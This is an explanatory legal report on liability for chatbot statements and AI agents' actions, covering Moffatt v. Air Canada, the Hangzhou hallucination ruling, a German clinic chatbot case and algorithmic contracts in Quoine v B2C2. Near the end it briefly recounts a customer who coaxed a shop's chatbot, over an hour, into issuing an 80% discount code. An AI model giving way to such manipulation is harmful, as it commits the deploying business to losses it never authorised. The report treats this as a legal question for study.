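# How courts and regulators have treated chatbot statements and AI agents' actions under existing law

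## How can anyone be liable for what an AI system says or does?

The law of AI liability determines who must pay compensation, or change their conduct, when an AI system causes harm. Few countries have written liability rules specifically for AI. Courts and regulators mostly use older law on contracts, carelessness, false statements, defective goods, privacy, discrimination and computer hacking, and apply it to words and actions that no person individually chose.

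In this report, a developer builds an AI model or the product around it. A deployer is a business that uses an AI system in its operations, for example on its website or in hiring. A user talks to the system or gives it a task. One company can hold two of these roles at once, as an airline does if it builds the chatbot on its own website. A system's output is what it produces, such as text, a score or a recommendation. An AI agent is a system that also takes actions, such as browsing, buying or changing files.

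### Why the system itself is not a defendant

Courts can hold only persons liable. In law, persons include human beings, called natural persons, and juristic persons, which are organisations such as companies that can own property, make contracts and appear in court under their own names. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper that opposes legal personhood for AI, follows the traditional account that traces the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who in 1250 explained how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul. Companies have this status because legislation grants it, and no legislature in the United States, Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Singapore or China has granted it to software.

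The fullest account of who is liable for AI harms is a July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel that explains how English law is likely to treat new technology. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so courts must allocate responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. China's Supreme People's Court took the same view in guidance to judges on 7 September 2026. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidance holds developers, providers and users responsible according to their conduct, and that none of them escapes responsibility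 merely because a machine generated the harmful content.

According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or contain related provisions, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which the state's House passed by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

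The opposite worry is that a victim may have nobody to sue. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in 2025 of "liability gaps", meaning harms for which no person or company is liable. *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (Legal Cheek, 2025) reports that the Commission raised legal personality for AI as a possible remedy but doubted that current systems were advanced enough to warrant it. Delaware has gone furthest towards trying something similar. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan for a legal entity run by an AI agent. The entity could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial scheme. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the plan was still a proposed law in mid-November 2026. Even under that plan, the defendant would be a registered entity, much as in a lawsuit against an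 ordinary company.

### Attribution

An AI system cannot itself be held liable, so a claimant has to connect its output or action to a person or company that can be. Attribution is the step in which a court treats that output or action as the person's or company's own.

A claimant in China failed at this step. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the system described a campus that did not exist. It repeated the claim when he objected. Once he produced proof, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it turned out to be wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the judges held that the system could not make a binding promise itself because it lacked "civil subject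 status", and that the developer had never authorised it to make promises for the company. Neither side appealed, and the January 2026 judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

A Canadian tribunal had reached the opposite result in 2024, when it held Air Canada to what the airline's chatbot had told a customer about a discount. The English taskforce's account helps explain the difference. It concluded that courts are more likely to attribute a statement to a company that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts the output, or publishes it without adequate oversight. Air Canada did the first of these by putting a chatbot on its website to answer customers, whereas Liang was using an AI system to look up facts about somebody else's university.

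A claimant can sometimes base a claim on what people did rather than on what the system produced. The taskforce observed that in many cases the carelessness may lie in how people designed, tested or deployed the system, which makes the wrong the company's own. The claimant also doesn't have to choose only one company to pursue. Developers and deployers usually have contracts that settle which of them pays if something goes wrong, but those contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that PYMNTS reported in *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). An injured customer can sue the deployer, which can then try to recover the money from the developer.

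### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers use the word "agent" differently, which causes confusion here. For computer scientists, an agent is roughly anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, narrows this to systems with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement.

A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. The standard American definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that courts often follow. Under this definition, both people must agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The relationship gives the agent powers and duties. A travel agent with authority to book a holiday can commit the customer to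 paying for it. The travel agent must also put the customer's interests first, and the customer can sue if the agent takes a secret commission.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who tells an AI system to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. A human travel agent could do the same task, but the software has agreed to nothing and has no money to pay damages. The *Restatement* therefore treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", closer in law to a telephone than to a travel agent. Its drafters added the words "at present", and scholars disagree about whether the rule should still apply as software becomes more capable.

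Companies, however, can be legal agents, and the two meanings of "agent" are easy to confuse when a company sells an AI tool. In a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a federal court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was an agent of the employers that used its product. Similarly, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligent use of AI even if the employer is blameless, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in its account of the English statement. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it requires a human wrongdoer.

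### Fault and causation

Attribution determines whose conduct is in question, but the claimant usually also has to prove something about that conduct. A simple example without AI shows what this involves. A bakery sells a cake labelled "no nuts". The cake contains nuts, and a customer with an allergy falls ill.

A defendant is negligent when they owe someone a duty of care and cause harm by failing to take reasonable care towards that person. If the baker mixed the cake in a bowl that still had almond paste in it, a court would probably find negligence, because a careful baker would have washed the bowl. Intent concerns what the baker knew and wanted. For example, she may have known about the nuts and still sold the cake as nut-free. Strict liability depends on neither carelessness nor intent. If the nuts came in a sealed sack of flour and no reasonable check would have revealed them, the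 baker did nothing wrong. Under many product liability laws, she would still have to pay because the cake was defective and injured someone.

In each version the customer must also prove causation. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, so the claim fails if the customer had eaten peanuts at lunch and would have fallen ill anyway. Another person's independent choice can also defeat the claim. If a stranger maliciously sprinkles nuts on the cake after the sale, courts will normally not treat the bakery as the legal cause of the illness.

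If a chatbot on the bakery's website, rather than a label, tells the customer the cake is safe, a court cannot find the chatbot careless. It has to examine the people behind it, for instance by asking whether anyone at the bakery tested it with questions about allergies. Intent becomes much harder to prove. For deceit, the English claim for deliberate or reckless lies, the taskforce concluded that a developer or user must have intended the false output, or not cared whether it was true, and must also have intended someone to believe it. Causation can also be difficult to prove, because if nobody can work out why the system gave its answer, nobody can easily show what it would have answered had the bakery been more careful.

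A defendant might also argue that the AI system was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may still point to the fault of others. The English taskforce reached a similar conclusion without a statute. It thought it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Under both approaches, a defendant may gain much more by proving that nobody could have expected what the system did than by proving that it acted alone.

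Countries differ more over strict liability. Under the Chinese guidance, people claiming for harm from AI must prove fault unless another law provides otherwise. Zhao reports that the court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry. The Hangzhou judges had already classed AI-generated content as a service, which kept Liang's case outside product liability. In England, Freshfields reports, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably applies to AI mainly where it forms part of a physical product. American courts apply each state's law case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot a fourteen-year-old boy had talked to for months before he killed himself. The company had argued that it provided a service and that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's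 words as speech. Conway accepted neither argument (Schneier, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, 2026).

### How much a legal result proves

The Florida ruling carries limited weight because it decided only Character.AI's motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a case early. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim. A denial lets the claim proceed. Nobody has yet tested the evidence, and other judges are free to disagree on the law. A newly filed complaint carries even less weight, since it contains only one side's allegations.

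A preliminary injunction is a temporary court order issued before trial. The judge predicts who will win, based on the evidence so far, and weighs the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. In March 2026 a federal court granted one against Perplexity, whose AI shopping agent had been logging into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Such an order can stop a product at once, but the judge's prediction may prove wrong at trial. The losing side can also appeal immediately, and the Perplexity dispute went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

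Few civil cases reach a jury. A verdict follows a full trial and resolves the disputed facts between the parties, so it is strong evidence of how ordinary people react to a company's conduct. But it has little value as precedent, because jurors normally give no reasoned opinion for later courts to follow, and the trial judge or an appeals court may set the verdict aside. For example, a California jury's finding in March 2026 that Meta had been negligent in designing Instagram did not bind any other jury.

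Appeal rulings carry the most weight because appeals judges decide questions of law in written reasons that lower courts in their territory must generally follow. But one federal appeals court does not bind another, and some rulings are marked as non-binding. On questions of state law, a federal court can only predict what the state's highest court would decide. An appeal against a preliminary injunction also leaves the final outcome open, because the order under review is provisional.

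The Air Canada ruling came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, often without lawyers. The ruling binds only the two parties, although a later judge may find its reasoning persuasive. The English taskforce's statement is official guidance and binds nobody. The Chinese opinions are also guidance and create no new law, but lower judges can be expected to follow them because they come from the country's highest court.

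A settlement sets no legal precedent, so the next claimant with the same complaint has to argue the legal point from the beginning. The parties agree to end the case, usually before a court has ruled on the disputed question and often on confidential terms. The defendant typically admits nothing. A company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more or expose its internal messages, and a family with a strong claim may accept less than a jury would award because it cannot wait years for the money. The size of a settlement is therefore weak evidence of who was right.

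### The regulators

Regulators can also settle with a company through a consent order, which is binding but usually involves no admission of fault. The order shows how the regulator interprets the law, and other companies often adjust their behaviour to match, but no court has ruled on that interpretation in a contested case.

In the United States, many of these orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Its main power is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and does not require proof that a company meant to deceive. The FTC can order a company to stop a practice, or ask a court to do so. It can also demand remedies specific to AI. In 2021, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. But it usually cannot fine a company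 for a first breach of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, took away its preferred way of getting refunds for consumers. Once an order is in place, each later violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, enforce state consumer protection laws, under which they can generally ask a court for an injunction, civil penalties and refunds. They often act together. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Because each state filed separately, different courts may reach different answers on nearly the same text. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had made against Meta and settled in August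 2026, but that settlement produced no ruling that the states could rely on against OpenAI.

Every country in the European Union has an independent data protection authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. These authorities have stronger direct powers than the FTC. Without first going to court, they can demand information, order a company to correct or erase personal data, and ban it from processing such data, temporarily or permanently. Such a ban can force a chatbot service to close in that country. The authorities can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can challenge these decisions in a national court, and individuals who want compensation must bring their own claims there.

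## Must a company stand by what its chatbot tells a customer?

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers had to decide whether the airline owed a customer a discount, worth a few hundred dollars, that its website's chatbot had described in error. Courts in China and Germany have since dealt with similar mistakes under other kinds of law.

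### A discount after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for travel after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they filled in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

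Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the following months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still would not pay, but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

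Moffatt claimed $880. Rivers awarded $650.88, because he thought the $380 fare did not include taxes and airport charges. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. Rivers also made two $10 arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour, so on his own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

### The elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, roughly a false statement, made without reasonable care, that costs someone money. He took its five elements from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. A claimant has to show that each element is more likely than not to be true.

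The defendant must first owe the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found that this duty arose from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer.

The statement must also be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. This was easy to show, since the airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot and its representative had admitted the problem by email.

The third element, negligence, required Moffatt to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Rivers found that it had not, because the airline did not explain why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A finding of carelessness would normally rest on how Air Canada built, tested or supervised the chatbot, but both of these reasons concern what a customer should have to do.

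The claimant must also have reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers accepted that Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not. He did not record whether Moffatt had opened the link in the chatbot's answer, but the Canadian law firm Lerners reports that Moffatt had not. A stricter judge might have given this more weight, because the correct rule was one click away.

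Finally, the reliance must have caused a loss. Moffatt told the tribunal that they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers believed them because they had asked about the discount before booking and pursued the refund diligently afterwards. He also accepted their figure of $380 for the bereavement fare. Air Canada was best placed to show the actual fare but produced no evidence of it, so he inferred that it had none that would help its case.

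Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, not to enforce what the company said. The distinction made little practical difference in this case, because Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with the bereavement fare and so awarded roughly the discount the chatbot had described. This distinction matters much more when a chatbot promises a large sum to someone who has lost nothing.

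### Air Canada's three defences

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The defence would have been odd even for human staff, since companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada did not explain its argument, but Barry Allan, a law lecturer at the University of Otago, wondered whether the airline had borrowed it from defamation cases in which courts had held that Google was not responsible for search results produced without human intervention.

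The second defence was that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Rivers rejected it for the reasons he had given on negligence and reliance.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which sets out the terms on which it carries passengers. It described the relevant terms but did not give the tribunal a copy, and Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should have known to provide one. The defence therefore failed for lack of evidence. Rivers did not decide whether a term could protect an airline from its chatbot's mistakes, so another company could still raise the point if it produced the contract. Kelvin Low, another legal scholar, doubted that such an exclusion would necessarily be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

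### How much weight Moffatt can carry

The American Bar Association's Business Law Today observed that the ruling "is not a court decision". Rivers decided the case on paper, without a hearing, and no later judge has to follow his decision. An employee represented Air Canada. In a discussion headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Daly (2024) noted that the tribunal's rules generally keep lawyers out, and that a company of Air Canada's size would normally have sent one. Hedley (2024), in the same discussion, thought that Rivers had analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

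The criticism applies much more to negligence than to attribution. Low thought the passage on attribution "must be correct": companies may make statements with any technology they like, but they are liable if the statements are misrepresentations. Older cases support him. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman cites one about automated copying between property websites, in which a British Columbia judge wrote that "liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question".

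Sookman regretted that the tribunal had so little information on the question of negligence. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used. It could have described how it trained and tested the system and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless, and Sookman suspected that future cases would focus on this point. Air Canada also did not appear to rely on a website disclaimer, although companies commonly disclaim liability for an AI system's mistakes in their published terms.

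He later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association magazine, the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case applies long-settled law about programmed computers. An airline that writes the wrong refund rule into a script has made an ordinary human mistake. The careless act is harder to identify when a language model generates a false sentence after being given only correct documents.

Even so, the ruling is a fair indication of the likely starting point in a consumer dispute. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons, writing in the firm's Out-Law News, read it as a sign that courts will look first to the business that deployed the chatbot, because it is better placed than the customer to make sure the answers are right.

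### The Hangzhou promise

The system in Liang's case was certainly generative AI. It invented a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan, and he sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against him in December 2025, and the case became widely known in January 2026. The most detailed account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in Zhejiang province's legal newspaper, 浙江法治报. It reports that the system made the promise while still insisting that the campus existed, and admitted the error only after Liang supplied the university's own admissions information. Sixth Tone reports that the promise came after he supplied this proof, but the difference did not affect the result.

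Liang argued that the promise bound the developer, and that the false information had misled him, cost him a chance to apply and put him to the expense of checking it. The court had to deal with the promise first. In Chinese law, as in most systems, a promise binds only if it expresses someone's intention to be bound, and the court gave four reasons why this one did not express the developer's:

- An AI system has no legal personality, so it could not act as the developer's messenger, agent or representative.
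- The developer had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate an intention of its own.
- Ordinary social expectations and trading customs did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind.
- Nothing showed that the developer had ever told the outside world that it would stand by what the model generated.

The first reason would apply to every chatbot. The other three depend on how a company presents and uses its system, so the answer could be different if, for instance, a shop sets up its chatbot to offer discounts.

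### What care the developer owed

The court then considered whether the developer had wronged Liang by giving him false information. It applied the general fault rule in China's Civil Code and rejected strict product liability, partly because an open-ended text service has no specific purpose to inspect its quality against, and partly because the provider cannot sufficiently predict or control each answer. Liang claimed only financial loss, not injury to his body, property or reputation. The court would not infer a wrong from such loss alone, so he had to show that the developer had breached a duty of care.

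According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the judges said the duty should change as the technology develops. They divided it into three parts. A provider has a strict duty to keep out content the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning at the right moment when a question involves serious interests such as personal safety. It must also use industry-standard accuracy measures, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before answering. The judges expected more of services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship.

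Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the ruling in 浙江法治报, explained the difference between the first and last parts. A provider is at fault for prohibited content whatever precautions it took, but it is at fault for an inaccurate answer only if its precautions were inadequate. The developer met this standard because it had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and had used retrieval-augmented generation.

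Liang had also offered no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially influenced his decision about where to apply. Either point would have defeated his compensation claim even if the developer had been careless. The three-part duty is therefore a useful indication of how Chinese judges may reason, but courts have not yet applied it to a claimant who suffered real harm. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers left open what the court would require if a false answer led to psychological harm or a death. They also noted in February 2026 that the full judgment was not public.

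### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

The facts explain much of the difference between the two outcomes. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, so Air Canada knew the right answers and could have tested for them. The system Liang used took questions on every subject, and the Hangzhou judges thought current technology could not check all its answers for accuracy. The Chinese developer also presented evidence of its precautions, while Air Canada presented none. An airline with test records and a clear warning beside the chat window might have done better. But Rivers's view that customers need not double-check a company's website suggests that a general warning would not always be enough.

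The two claimants also wanted different things. Moffatt wanted back money spent because of a false statement about an existing policy. Liang wanted, in part, to enforce a new promise, and he had spent nothing because of it, so in British Columbia he would probably have failed on the last element of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt might have had a reasonable case in Hangzhou, since customers expect an airline's website to state the airline's rules correctly.

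Chinese consumers now often complain about this kind of chatbot. The China Consumers Association analysed complaints from the first half of 2026 and found companies whose customer service chatbots had made definite promises about fees, discounts or refunds. Customers relied on these promises when they bought, but the companies then refused to honour them because an AI answer "does not represent the company's position", according to *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026), a report in the national legal newspaper 法治日报. *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026), from the *People's Daily* app, describes a food courier surnamed Ma who appealed against a 50 yuan fine from his delivery platform. The platform's chatbot agreed to refund the fine, but a human employee then told him that the chatbot's replies were for reference only.

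A Chinese national standard on how chatbots and staff should share customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. According to *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026), in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, a chatbot may describe the rules on prices, refunds and compensation and collect documents, but an employee or a standardised procedure should give the final confirmation. The standard is voluntary and carries no penalties, but regulators and courts may use it to judge whether a company's service was adequate.

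Wu Yansong, who helped draft the standard, says that companies cannot refuse to honour a promise simply because an algorithm generated it. That is a drafter's opinion, and a company could try to cite the same standard to argue that customers should now know that only staff can confirm a refund. Liao Huaixue, a lawyer whom the overseas edition interviewed, would look at how the company set up the chatbot. If the company put it at its official service desk, let it look up information and confirm orders, and gave no clear warning, customers could reasonably believe that they were dealing with the company. This is close to Rivers's reasoning and fits the Hangzhou court's third reason.

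### A German clinic's chatbot

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm went further than either of the earlier rulings on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, used a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025, someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were and offered an appointment. When asked further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the two additional titles do not exist in Germany.

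The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent the company a warning. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped it from using the word for "specialist". But the company would not sign a binding promise to avoid such claims, so the association sued under Germany's Unfair Competition Act. The Act prohibits misleading commercial conduct that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Because the association wanted an injunction rather than damages, it did not have to show that any patient had relied on the answers or lost money.

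Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously. The judges replied that a business can act through software. They relied on a 2021 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated documents from an automatic contract generator as the work of the company that ran it. They accepted that nobody could trace how the chatbot reached a particular answer, but thought this made no legal difference. They reasoned that Aesthetify had decided to use the chatbot and set its limits, and that it had corrected the fault easily, which showed how much control it had.

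The company also pointed out that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and, it said, trained it only on accurate material from Aesthetify. The judges rejected this argument too, because German law made the company answerable for its contractor. They did not regard the chatbot as a third party whose misconduct Aesthetify had merely failed to prevent. Even if they had, they added, the company would have lost, because patients considering cosmetic treatment were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and a careful business would have checked those answers before launch.

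Aesthetify's last argument was that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The judges knew of no evidence for this. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and said the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. A Hangzhou judge had taken nearly the opposite view, urging people to treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching and never to believe it blindly. The different settings explain some of the disagreement, since patients have more reason to trust a clinic's own website than users have to trust a general chatbot's answer about a university's campuses.

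The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was not yet final in June, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Later in May, a Munich court likewise treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content, in a case about false statements concerning businesses (LG München I, 2026).

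DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable American decision as of June 2026. The firm suggested that the Canadian and German rulings may point towards holding companies, in effect, strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites tell consumers. Strict liability is plausible for orders to stop a misleading claim but less certain for compensation, because Rivers made a brief finding of negligence and the Hamm court awarded customers no compensation.

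The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is responsible for an answer a user provoked with leading questions. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a similar dispute, known only from a social media post. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would be difficult, because a court may well think it unreasonable to rely on a discount obtained in this way. The customer's better argument would be that the order had already created a contract, since a contract can bind a business even if it was neither careless nor misleading.

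## Can software make a binding contract for the person who uses it?

People made contracts through machines long before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English car park case, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. In 2007, the English High Court held that insurers had to honour policies that brokers' software had priced and issued automatically, even if nobody at the insurer knew about them. These cases are harder to apply to an AI agent that shops for its user, because the user may not have chosen the product, the price or the seller.

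### "Electronic agents" in American law

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for US states to enact, addresses whether software can make a binding contract for its user. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as any program or automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it. An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense and need not be intelligent, so an ordinary website checkout qualifies.

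Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. Colorado's version, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction*, states that other law determines the contract's terms.

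Under section 14, a contract can be formed even if no human approved the deal, but the section does not settle who is bound by it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

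The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) has a matching provision that also covers New York. Courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person being bound. Congress did not explain when that condition is met. A user whose software ignored a clear instruction could therefore argue that the purchase was not theirs, although the "tool" approach makes that argument hard to win.

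Section 10 of the uniform act lets an individual undo an error made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page can escape the extra purchases, but must tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this protection in its terms. The section fits poorly when the individual gave the right instruction and their own agent made the error. In that case the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the leading judgment on how it applies to contracts made between computers comes from Singapore.

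### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly placing orders to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program placed these orders using prices copied from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, the exchange slowly ran out of orders.

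Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because so few orders were left, Quoine's system calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of the software, had worried that it would stop working if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April, the software sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account when Quoine's system sold some 3,000 on its behalf.

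Boonen saw the trades early the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, pointing out that a completed order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms. Quoine had also published a risk statement that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake.

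### Whose knowledge counts

A mistake by one side rarely undoes a contract, because the other side needs to be able to rely on the agreement. Singapore law makes two exceptions. The contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both exceptions depend on the other party's knowledge, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

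Four of the five appeal judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, held that the two algorithms had formed valid contracts. They drew on the English ticket machine and insurance cases. They also held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input, so a judge can work backwards from an odd result and ask why the programmer wrote the program that way.

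To decide this, the majority asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that mistake. The judges also considered what he learned later, up to the moment of the trades. Otherwise, a trader could discover that a counterparty's system was broken and profit by leaving the program running.

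Boonen passed this test. The trial judge accepted his evidence that the price was mainly meant to keep the software working and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. Boonen had thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs had worked as written, and the customers were wrong about whether Quoine's platform would function properly, which was not a term of their contract with B2C2.

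Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it defeated B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held its bitcoin on trust. The court did not decide how much Quoine had to pay, because the trial had left damages for a later stage.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a contract term, but thought the error was just as fundamental in human terms and that equity should provide a remedy. He objected that the majority's test required Boonen either to have foreseen these particular trades or to have believed that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. No programmer could foresee particular trades, and one who had any other reason for setting the price would not meet the second condition.

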